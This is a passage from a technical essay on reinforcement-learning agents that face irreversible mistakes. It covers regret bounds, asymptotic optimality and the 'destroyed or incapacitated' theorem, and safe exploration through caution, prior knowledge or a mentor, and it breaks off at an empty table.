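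The argument continued in the journal *Econ Journal Watch*, in an exchange that ended without agreement. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, called ergodicity economics traditional growth maximisation with "a new metaphysical justification". They hold that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can do without psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, answered that Ford and Kay mistakenly believe the theory covers only cases in which no measurable uncertainty remains. They grant that the criticism would be justified if that were so.

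For someone designing an agent, part of the dispute is about who bears the losses. Peters accepts averaging over a group if its members share their payouts, and the betting game shows why. Two agents that stake everything but divide their combined wealth equally after each toss typically lose only 0.2% a round, and three typically gain 1.6%. The owner of a large fleet that pools its earnings this way can come close to the 5% growth of the ensemble average, but a lone agent can't.

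A lone agent also can't make every choice by comparing growth rates. In the betting game, almost every run with the same stake has the same long-run growth rate, so the agent can choose the stake that maximises it. The workshop robot's lifetime average is a certain 0.5 if it stays, but either 1 or 0 if it takes the chute. Maximising the time average doesn't settle this choice, because the average after taking the chute is uncertain until the robot lands somewhere. The designer has to decide how much a good life in the warehouse is worth relative to a ruined one in the pit, and a utility function expresses that kind of judgement.

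## Why trying everything is unsafe when mistakes are permanent

We can use a utility function to decide whether the workshop robot should take the chute only if we know where the chute leads. A learning agent usually doesn't know, and the standard way to find out is to try it. But once the robot takes an exit from the fork, it can never go back and choose another.

### Two forks that no agent can tell apart

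Suppose the fork's exits are marked only "left" and "right", and the left exit leads to region A in one version of the fork and to region B in another. An agent with no prior information can't tell the versions apart before it chooses, so it goes left with the same probability $q$ in both. Compared with the best achievable gain of 1, its expected regret after $T$ steps is

$$1 + 0.8\,(1-q)(T-1) \quad\text{in the first version,}\qquad 1 + 0.8\,q\,(T-1) \quad\text{in the second.}$$

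The average of the two regrets is $1 + 0.4(T-1)$ for every $q$, where the 1 is the reward that every agent misses on the step into a region. At least one of the regrets must be as large as the average, so every agent has linear regret in at least one version. After that first step, an agent that always goes left loses nothing in the first version and 0.8 per step in the second, while one that flips a coin loses an expected 0.4 per step in both.

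Refusing to choose an exit doesn't prevent linear regret either. Suppose the agent can also wait at the start for a reward of $w$ per step. It learns nothing about the exits by waiting, and if it waits forever, it loses $1-w$ per step in both versions. If $w$ is 0.9, it loses only 0.1 per step, which is much better than guessing an exit, but its regret still grows linearly.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a starker example, taken from a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter. In one environment, one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two outcomes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent risks a permanent loss whether it takes the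 action or avoids it.

Plaut and colleagues classify the assumptions that researchers use to get around the problem. Some researchers assume the agent has knowledge in advance, and others assume it can ask for help. Most assume that every error is recoverable, usually because the environment resets or the MDP is communicating. Plaut and colleagues also put in this last group the less obvious approach of judging an agent only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up.

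### Criteria that forgive the first mistake

The best-known criterion of this kind is *asymptotic optimality*, which Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined for agents that may face any environment in some large class. Let $h_t$ be the agent's history before step $t$, and let $\gamma_k$ be the weight it gives to the reward at step $k$. The value of a policy $\pi$ is

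$$V^\pi(h_t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_t\Big], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.2 means the future is worth as much as a reward of 0.2 at every step. $V^*(h_t)$ is the highest value that any policy can achieve from the same history.

An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment in the class, the gap $V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t)$ goes to zero with probability 1. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of these gaps over all steps so far goes to zero. For example, suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and another does so with probability 1/3. A strongly optimal agent's probability of pulling the worse lever must go to zero, but a weakly optimal agent may always pull it at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because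 those steps make up a fraction of all steps that shrinks to zero.

Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current history. In region B, the best possible value is 0.2 and the agent gets 0.2, so the gap is zero from the second step onwards. Every agent at the fork is therefore asymptotically optimal, whichever exit it takes. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, by their definition, an agent that deliberately walked into an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal, and they suspect that no criterion for learning in non-ergodic environments can avoid this.

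Leike shows that such leniency does no harm if the environment is *recoverable* and the discounting meets some mild conditions. In that case, an agent whose expected gap from the optimal value goes to zero also has sublinear regret. An environment is recoverable if the value an agent can still expect after following the worst possible policy for $t$ steps approaches the value it could expect after behaving optimally for $t$ steps, as $t$ grows. The fork is not recoverable, because the difference stays at 0.8.

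A similar criterion for ordinary MDPs sets a limit on the number of mistakes. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, give a unified analysis of algorithms that meet it, including E3 and R-MAX. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the underlying definition, which comes from Sham Kakade. It counts the steps at which

$$V^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t) < V^*(s_t) - \varepsilon$$

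where $\mathcal{A}_t$ is the policy the algorithm is following at step $t$ and $V$ is the ordinary discounted value. An algorithm is *PAC-MDP* ("probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this count stays below a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, the largest reward, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $\log(1/\delta)$.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, going to A from the start of the fork is worth 99 in discounted reward, and going to B is worth 19.8. An agent that goes to B loses 79.2, but the definition counts this as a single mistake. If a ten-step corridor led to the fork, an agent that was going to choose B would make eleven mistakes, because a step counts whenever the agent's policy from there on is bad. The count would stay at eleven however long the agent ran.

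The criterion can even be easier to satisfy when a trap is permanent. To prove that learning requires many mistakes, *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) uses an MDP in which a choice leads to a good or a bad state, both almost impossible to leave. The agent eventually gets out and faces the choice again, so its mistakes add up. If it could never leave either state, it could make that mistake only once.

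*Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) counts it as an advantage that PAC-MDP guarantees need no reset, no simulator and no assumption about which states the agent can reach. The guarantees do hold without these, but only because they ignore what the agent has already lost. The paper itself criticizes PAC-MDP algorithms for exploring too much. They collect little reward for a long time, and researchers who want good experimental results tune them until the guarantee no longer applies. R-MAX, for example, plans as if any action it has tried too few times led to the maximum reward, so it seeks out untried actions even when they lead into traps.

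Plaut and colleagues object that criteria of this kind ignore whether another policy would have led to better states. A robotic vehicle that has crashed can still do well by such a criterion if it acts optimally after the crash, even if another policy would have avoided it. The objection may also apply to deviation regret.

### How hard it is to be asymptotically optimal

Every agent satisfies this criterion at the fork, but it is very hard to satisfy in *every* environment that a computer program could simulate. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic environments of this kind if the discounting is also computable.

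The proof uses two environments. In the first, the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". The second environment is identical up to that point, but after it a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 per step. The agent never makes such a run, so it sees the same rewards in both environments and keeps getting 1/2 when a value of at least 3/4 was available.

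Leike stresses that this result covers only deterministic policies. An agent that randomises can explore with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. This probability goes to zero, but the agent still explores infinitely often because the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit.

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) used this loophole to design an agent called Inq. For every length $m$, Inq works out the $m$-step plan from which it expects to learn most about its environment. It starts each plan with a probability that rises with the expected information, up to a cap of $1/(m^2(m+1))$. Because the information it can gain is finite, the total probability of exploring goes to zero. They prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided that it doesn't become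 more and more far-sighted. So at least an idealised agent with unlimited computing power can meet the criterion.

### The "try everything" lemma

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020), by the same three researchers, examines what such an agent does in a dangerous environment. Its one assumption about the true environment, called *No Heaven*, is that the value of the agent's future never approaches the maximum of 1. The agent may receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, but not at nearly every step over the period that significantly affects this value. Region A of the fork violates the assumption because an agent there gets 1 at every step. If A gave 0.9 per step, the assumption would hold.

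The lemma also uses the term *context* for a set of histories that a program can recognise, such as all those that end with the robot in room 2. The lemma applies to any context that occurs infinitely often, any deterministic policy that a program can compute, and any number of steps $m$. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will infinitely often follow that policy for $m$ steps in a row from that context.

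The ring of rooms with a trapdoor shows why trying everything is unsafe. Suppose each room gives a reward of 0.9 per step, the cellar gives 0, and a robot keeps returning to room 2 forever without ever using the trapdoor.

1. Imagine a second environment that is identical except that using the trapdoor brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on. A program could simulate it, so the robot has to do well there too.
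2. Since the robot never uses the trapdoor, both environments produce the same histories with the same probabilities, and the robot behaves identically in both.
3. In the second environment, the best achievable value in room 2 is 1, while the robot's value is 0.9. This gap of 0.1 recurs on every visit and never goes to zero, so the robot isn't strongly asymptotically optimal.

The argument requires only that the robot can't rule out the possibility that the trapdoor leads somewhere good. If an action is survivable, trying it once isn't enough, because after any finite number of disappointing attempts there is still a computable environment in which the next one brings maximal reward forever. The proof covers plans of several steps by induction, showing that an agent that completes the first $m-1$ steps of a plan infinitely often must also complete step $m$ infinitely often.

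One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but he worried that he might be missing a huge opportunity. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues call an event *accessible infinitely often* if there is a context that keeps recurring, a computable policy, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$, such that following the policy for $k$ steps from that context causes the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, the event *becomes inaccessible*.

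Their main theorem states that if the No Heaven assumption holds and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. The proof is short. As long as the event remains accessible, the agent will try the policy that can cause it infinitely often. The chance that $n$ separate attempts all fail to cause it is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

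which goes to zero. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, the agent has about an even chance of surviving 693 attempts and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

The theorem applies equally to destruction and to winning a prize, since nothing in it is specific to destruction. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything it observes. To show that a formal definition is possible in principle, they suggest defining it as the set of histories that would convince a particular person that the agent had been destroyed.

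They call an agent *incapacitated* if destruction becomes inaccessible before it happens. They concede that the word doesn't fit a program that only plays chess and never had any means of destroying itself. But they argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, being unable to destroy itself would mean a huge loss of capacity. They compare such an agent to a patient in a psychiatric hospital, where even a pen can be used for self-harm.

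The word "incapacitated" is still somewhat loaded. If somebody nails the trapdoor shut before the robot uses it, the robot counts as incapacitated because it can't reach the cellar, although it can still earn 0.9 per step in the rooms above. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a safe and productive agent in a well-protected place, but it does rule out an agent that keeps the ability to ruin itself and never uses it. We would want an agent that can drive a car or control a power station to be of this second kind.

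For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker: the event must either happen or stop being *regularly* accessible. Regular access requires the context to keep occurring in more than some fixed share of all steps. If a dangerous bridge opened only at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the agent could stay off it forever. But an agent can't make a permanent hazard inaccessible just by keeping away from it, because the policy in the definition can include the journey there. If a robot can always reach a staircase and throw itself down within 50 steps, the fall is regularly accessible wherever the robot spends its time.

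Leike had already stated the conclusion informally in 2016, in wording suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." An asymptotically optimal agent has to enter a trap to find out what is there, because it might contain a high reward.

Cohen and colleagues also ran a small simulation on a grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave a reward of 1 three times out of four. About one square in five held a trap that gave −30 at every step forever. They tested Inq and two other exploring agents, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. Averaged over 20 runs, all three did worse than an agent that left its exploration to a mentor, because they explored until they fell into traps. The traps were common and the agents planned only six steps ahead, so the result illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how soon such an agent would make a permanent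 mistake in other environments.

It is also unclear whether the theorem for weakly optimal agents covers Thompson sampling, which repeatedly samples an environment from its current beliefs and acts optimally for it for a while. Cohen and colleagues call Thompson sampling weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike proved that its *expected* gap goes to zero, which is a different property, and left open whether it is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues do state that all three agents try everything, even without the No Heaven assumption.

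### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that aren't asymptotically optimal, such as a *Bayes-optimal* agent. This agent starts with a prior probability for each possible environment, updates these probabilities as it learns, and chooses the policy with the highest expected value. It explores only when it expects the information to gain it more reward than it loses by exploring. The best-known example is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers all computable environments. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it isn't, because it can eventually stop exploring.

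Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives 0 forever or gives 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to action 1 giving 0 forever and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each possible $i$, so there is a 1/4 chance that action 1 gives 1 from step 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

An agent that never tries action 1 has a value of 0.5. If it tries action 1 once at step 0, and returns to action 0 if that fails, its expected value is

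$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$$

The Bayes-optimal agent must therefore explore early in its life.

Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. That rules out every $i$ up to 100, and the probability that action 1 will ever work falls to 1/103. Even if we assume that it would work on the very next attempt whenever it works at all, trying it again is worth at most

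$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.9 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455$$

This is less than 0.5, so the agent chooses action 0. The agent learns nothing about action 1 from action 0, so its beliefs don't change and it makes the same choice at every later step. By the same calculation, a failed attempt at any step from 9 onwards, not just step 100, ends exploration for good.

Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring, given what happens to agents that never stop. But if action 1 starts working at step 200, the agent will never find out, and it will earn 0.5 per step forever when it could have earned 1. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". His theorem, as Leike presents it, is that every Bayes-optimal agent for the class of all computable environments has some environment in which its value eventually stays 1/2 below the best achievable value.

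The outcome also depends heavily on the prior. Leike constructs a *dogmatic* prior, under which the agent is nearly certain that any departure from a particular policy leads to hell. As long as that policy brings a reasonable reward, the agent never tests the belief. In one of his examples, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can get stuck on a policy that is right a third of the time, although random guessing would be right half the time. Leike regards such priors as unnatural, but says nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

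A Bayes-optimal agent risks a permanent mistake whenever the expected reward is high enough, so it isn't necessarily cautious. It has to get the odds of that mistake from its prior. If nothing it can observe beforehand is evidence about those odds, it can't correct a poor prior before acting on it.

### How far the results reach

The lower bound at the fork requires only two small MDPs and holds for every algorithm from the second step onwards. It doesn't apply if the agent has any information about which exit is which. For example, a designer who knows that the left exit is the good one can program the agent to go left.

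Among other things, the theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires a very large class of environments. The proof of the lemma works only if the agent still considers it possible that a trapdoor leads to maximum reward forever, no matter how often similar trapdoors have led to bad outcomes. They see this generality as a strength, because a difficulty that arose only in finite MDPs might disappear as AI advances, just as they expect car crashes to become rarer as self-driving systems improve. But the generality also makes the standard of success unusually strict. By this standard, a person who refuses to jump off a roof to test whether they can fly is not asymptotically optimal, though hardly anyone would call that a failure of learning.

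The theorem also puts no bound on when the agent will be destroyed. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destroyed each time it explores, will explore only about 21 times in its first billion steps. It has a 98% chance of surviving those steps, although it is certain to be destroyed eventually. (This rule doesn't guarantee asymptotic optimality in all computable environments, because it can miss effects that appear more and more rarely.) As Leike remarks, any finite number of steps is irrelevant to asymptotic optimality. An agent could be perfectly cautious for a thousand years and then start trying everything. For an agent with a limited working life, the theorem is therefore a reason not to adopt asymptotic optimality as a goal, rather than a prediction that the agent will be destroyed. PAC-MDP algorithms can't put off exploring indefinitely,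 since they have to do most of it within a bounded number of mistakes.

The agents in these proofs start with no reliable knowledge of their environment. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with childhood, when parents try for years to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. By the time the child is on its own, it should know enough to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, and Plaut and colleagues' algorithm both replace some of the agent's own trial and error with a mentor's guidance.

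## Learning safely with caution, prior knowledge or a mentor

An agent can avoid a trap it has never seen if it refuses steps it probably couldn't undo, if its designer tells it what is safe, or if it can ask someone who knows. All three can replace the assumption that every state can be reached again, but caution alone does badly at the fork.

### Exploring only where return is likely

A novice learning to fly a model helicopter lifts it just off the ground, puts it down again, and stays low enough that switching off the engine still ends in a safe landing. Moldovan and Abbeel turn this habit into a constraint on exploration. Their agent has a belief $\beta$, which is a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in, and a home state $s_0$. It follows an exploration policy $\pi_o$ until a recall at a random time $T$, when it switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy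 is *$\delta$-safe* if there is a return policy for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_o}\Big[\Pr\nolimits_{\pi_r}\big(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } S_T\big)\Big] \ge \delta$$

where $S_T$ is the agent's state at the recall.

Two simpler definitions of safety fail. The first forbids dangerous states. If a bridge collapses on 1 in 100 crossings, a policy that crosses once survives with probability 0.99, but one that crosses a hundred times survives with probability 0.37, so we can't call the bridge itself safe or unsafe. The second definition requires only that a way back certainly exists. If the way back is through the left door in half of the possible MDPs and through the right door in the other half, and the wrong door is a trap, the agent has only an even chance of getting home.

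Averaging the possible MDPs into one can also overestimate the agent's chance of getting home. Suppose a door on the way is either always unlocked or always locked, with equal probability. In the averaged MDP, each push succeeds half the time, so an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get through, when its real chance is only 0.5.

Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this using 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause offers three alternatives. They build an MDP in which the way home has one stage per clause, and the agent can pass a stage only through a state whose alternative is true. The agent considers all choices of values equally likely. It has some chance of getting home exactly when the clauses can all be true together, so a method for deciding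 whether a safe policy exists would also solve 3SAT.

Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter constraint that is easy to compute. It plans in the averaged MDP but subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure about a transition. For a move that either always works or never does, and works with probability $p$, the penalty is $2p(1-p)$ per attempt. If the only way home is such a move with $p = 0.8$, the penalty is 0.32, and the computed chance of return $v$ satisfies

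$$v = -0.32 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2\,v$$

which gives $v = 0.6$ instead of the true 0.8. The algorithm thus doubles the estimated risk, and it gives the door that is locked half the time no chance at all.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested it on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could drive into a crater and be unable to get out. It started with rough height estimates from satellite images and could measure the ground around it more precisely. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

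| Required chance of return | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| none | 3,214 |

The cautious rover explored more because the unconstrained one soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the averaged MDP without the penalty did as badly as the unconstrained one, even with a required probability of 0.98.

The rover could see a crater before driving into it, and Moldovan and Abbeel consider such advance information critical for safety. However, the 0.98 guarantee applies to each plan rather than to the whole run, because the algorithm makes a new plan at every step, with the current state as home. If a hundred successive plans each carried an independent 2% risk, the rover would have a 13% chance of surviving them all.

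At the fork, an agent with a strict constraint refuses both exits, just as an agent with an accurate reset policy does.

### Learning which actions can be undone

The rover had a rule for which slopes it couldn't climb. An agent without such a rule might learn from experience which actions are reversible. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) define the reversibility of action $a$ in state $s$ as the highest probability, under any policy, of returning to $s$ afterwards. This is hard to calculate directly, so they use the order of events as a clue. In recordings of a kitchen, a whole glass always appears before its fragments, whereas an open cupboard appears before a closed one about as often as after it.

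They train a neural network on pairs of observations to predict which came first. For an action that leads from $s$ to $s'$, the estimated reversibility $\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that $s$ comes after $s'$ when both occur in the same record, averaged over the possible next states. If $\varphi_\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent's current policy $\pi$ returns to $s$, then

$$\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a) \ge \tfrac12\,\varphi_\pi(s,a)$$

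An estimate of 0.05 therefore means that the policy returns at most 10% of the time.

A low estimate may only mean that the agent does not go back, even though it could. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove a second bound for this case. If the policy takes every action with probability at least $\rho$, and $K$ steps are enough to undo $a$, the estimate must be at least $\rho^K/2$. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $K = 10$, that is $5 \times 10^{-11}$, too small to distinguish from zero. In practice, the method relies on agents whose behaviour is partly random and changes as they learn.

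The agent can use its estimate of how reversible an action is in two ways. One method subtracts a penalty from the reward for steps that look irreversible, so the agent still takes them if the reward is large enough. The other rejects any action whose estimated reversibility is below a threshold and draws another from the policy. In simple simulated tasks, agents learned in this way to avoid all failures without receiving any reward.

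An agent with one life has difficulty obtaining the recordings. The network can't learn that glasses break until the recordings include broken ones. Recordings of other agents could supply these examples, and the second method can then avoid irreversible actions from the agent's first step. But the method measures whether a step is permanent, not whether it is bad, and Grinsztajn and colleagues note that an irreversible step can remove a risk for good.

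*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises their method for never reversing a damaging step, and adds a rollback to a saved state when an action looks risky. The rollback is a reset, so it doesn't help where nobody can restore the world to an earlier state.

Robots also have to recognise irreversible situations from camera images. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) found that the vision-language model Qwen2-VL could barely do this when asked directly. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal representations was highly accurate. However, such classifiers did not transfer to robot tasks with a different structure, because failures look different there, so an agent that detects familiar accidents well can still miss new kinds.

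### Knowing in advance what is safe

A designer who knows the environment can give the agent a list of forbidden actions. In the ring with the trapdoor and cellar, forbidding the trapdoor leaves a communicating set of rooms in which UCRL2 can explore freely. The earlier guarantees hold again, but only if the list is complete. Plaut and colleagues note that some research on constrained MDPs assumes a complete list, while other work gives the agent a fully safe policy and periodic resets.

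A safe policy is easier to supply than a complete list, but it contains less information. For example, waiting in room 1 is a safe policy, but the robot can't learn from it whether the door to room 2 is safe. To improve on the policy it was given, the agent has to find out which departures from it are harmless.

One way to learn safely is to start from a small set of safe states and extend it gradually. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts unmeasured values from nearby measurements and gives a margin of error. The agent has to be confident that a new state is safe and that it can return from there to the safe set. In a simulation on 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain, the agent explored over 80% of the area it could reach safely.

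Neither condition was enough alone. A rover that ignored the need to return soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. A rover that checked only for a way back took unsafe steps, because its model treated every state as reachable. The full method left out some safe ground near a crater because it didn't have enough data to be confident there. Such an agent can't reach a good region if the only way there requires an irreversible step.

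Kosoy (2019) argues in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that needing prior knowledge is not a serious restriction for tasks people can already do, since someone has the knowledge. The challenge is getting that knowledge into the agent. People often can't write it down, but they can act on it while the agent watches.

### A mentor in a world with finitely many states

In Kosoy's setting, the agent can act itself or let a mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, act in its place. The agent knows the reward of every state and has $N$ hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. The mentor must never take an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward, and in every state it must take an optimal action with probability greater than some $\varepsilon$.

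At the start of each interval, the agent samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis it still considers possible says the mentor might take that action here. If so, the action must be safe, because the mentor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent lets the mentor act and updates its beliefs. It also discards hypotheses that have become too improbable.

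At the fork with unmarked exits, the agent has two hypotheses. Under one, the mentor would only go left, and under the other, only right, so neither action passes the check. The agent therefore delegates once and the mentor takes it to A, which solves a problem that no agent can solve alone.

The agent can also outperform its mentor. If a mentor wanders aimlessly around the ring but never uses the trapdoor, the agent learns that moving between the rooms is safe and can then work out which room is best. If the agent always delegated, it would wander aimlessly too.

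Kosoy measures regret with discounted rewards, rescaled so that it lies between 0 and 1. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, regret is at most a constant times

$$\Big(N^6 \ln N\,\big(\tfrac1\varepsilon + A\big)(\bar t + 1)\Big)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$, a relative of the bias span, measures how much a recoverable mistake can cost. The number of delegations grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. For $\gamma = 0.999999$, which corresponds to a horizon of a million steps, the last factor of the regret bound is 0.032. With ten hypotheses, however, $N^{6/4}$ is 32, which brings the bound back to 1 before we count the remaining factors. (Plaut and colleagues describe the bound as proportional to the number of states, but Kosoy states it in terms of $N$ and leaves a version with states to future work.)

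Maillard and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, give the agent a different kind of help. It can specify a policy and request a *rollout*, a record of what happens when that policy runs. At the fork, it could request one rollout for each exit and compare them. In a large class of multichain MDPs, what they call active regret grows like $\sqrt T$, and the agent needs only on the order of $\log T$ transitions from rollouts. The agent did better than R-MAX and UCRL in grid worlds. However, the rollouts have to come from a source that can survive the bad exit, such as a simulator or another robot.

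### Asking when no similar state has come up

With finitely many states, an agent that runs for long enough can ask a mentor about every one. In an infinite state space, it may never see the same state twice, so an answer about one state is useful only if it also applies to others. Plaut and colleagues address this problem in multichain MDPs with infinitely many states and no resets. Their agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never uses the rewards. It knows nothing about the environment, but it knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's.

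Each state is a point with $n$ coordinates. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It predicts what the mentor would do in the current state.
2. It looks through the unfamiliar states in which it asked for help earlier and the mentor chose this same action, and finds the nearest.
3. If the nearest one is further away than a threshold $\varepsilon$, or there is none, it asks. It then does what the mentor would do, and stores the state with the answer.
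4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. It still asks at random from time to time, to improve its predictions.

At the start of the fork nothing is stored, so the agent asks and goes to A.

#### Local generalization

The rule works only if similar states call for similar actions. Let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$, and let $\pi^m$ be the mentor's policy. *Local generalization* means that for some number $L$ and all states $s$ and $s'$,

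$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

The left side is the difference in risk between the right action for $s$ and the action the mentor would choose in $s'$. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray measuring 3 mm and 3.1 mm. If $L$ is 0.5 per millimetre, treating the larger spot as the mentor would treat the smaller one adds at most 0.05 to the chance of catastrophe.

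If the danger jumped at exactly 3 mm, size alone would be the wrong way to describe the spots, and a better description would have to place spots just under 3 mm far from those just over it. The agent must be able to measure the distance to the nearest stored state correctly, but it doesn't need to know $L$ or the coordinates.

#### Three reductions

The proof turns a guarantee for an easy problem into guarantees for harder ones in three steps, which Plaut and colleagues call reductions.

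Predicting the mentor's action is easy when the mentor reveals it after every step. Known algorithms make at most about $d\log T + 1/\sigma$ mistakes in $T$ steps. Here $d$ is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how varied the possible mentor policies are. The number $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, measures how spread out the distribution of the next state is. The next state is never more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely to fall in any given set of states as it would be under a fixed reference distribution.

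In the first reduction, the agent asks on only $k$ randomly chosen steps on average and learns from those alone. It takes $T/k$ times as long to notice a mistake, so the number of mistakes rises to about

$$\frac{T}{k}\Big(d\log k + \frac1\sigma\Big)$$

The second reduction adds the distance check, which makes these mistakes less dangerous. Any remaining mistake happens within $\varepsilon$ of a state where the mentor took the same action, so by local generalization it adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the chance of catastrophe. But the agent has to ask about every unfamiliar state. The number of points at least $\varepsilon$ apart that fit into a space of diameter $\mathrm{diam}$ is proportional to $(\mathrm{diam}/\varepsilon)^n$.

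In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) try to maximise the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Because small risks compound, the total added risk, not just the average per step, has to go to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows. They also prove that this is impossible without local generalization, even for a simple class of mentor policies.

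The third reduction extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, without changing the algorithm. The agent never observes $\mu$, so it behaves the same whatever $\mu$ is, and its guarantee holds for every $\mu$ that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose $\mu$ to be the probability that the next state falls in a particular set. The guarantee then limits how much the agent's chances of being in good or bad states can differ from the mentor's. If the total added risk is 0.03, the agent earns at most about 0.03 less reward per step than the mentor, or $0.03T$ less over $T$ steps.

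#### The final bounds and the cost of dimension

With $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$, the theorem gives

$$\text{Regret} \in O\!\Big(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\big(d\log T + \tfrac1\sigma\big)\Big)$$

$$\text{Queries} \in O\!\Big(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\big(d + \tfrac1\sigma + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{diam}^n]\big)\Big)$$

where $\mathrm{diam}$ is the largest distance between any two states the agent visits. (If an adversary may choose the states freely, the $1/\sigma$ terms disappear, and $d$ becomes a stricter measure called the Littlestone dimension.)

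Regret here is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state and then follow separate trajectories. Unlike asymptotic optimality, this criterion penalizes an agent that enters B when the mentor would have gone to A. Plaut and colleagues suggest that their result may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without resets.

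Both bounds grow more slowly than $T$, so the agent's loss per step and the rate at which it asks for help go to zero. How fast they fall depends on the number of coordinates. The table ignores constants, logarithms and the terms in brackets.

| Coordinates $n$ | Queries in a million steps | Steps until one in ten is a query |
|---|---|---|
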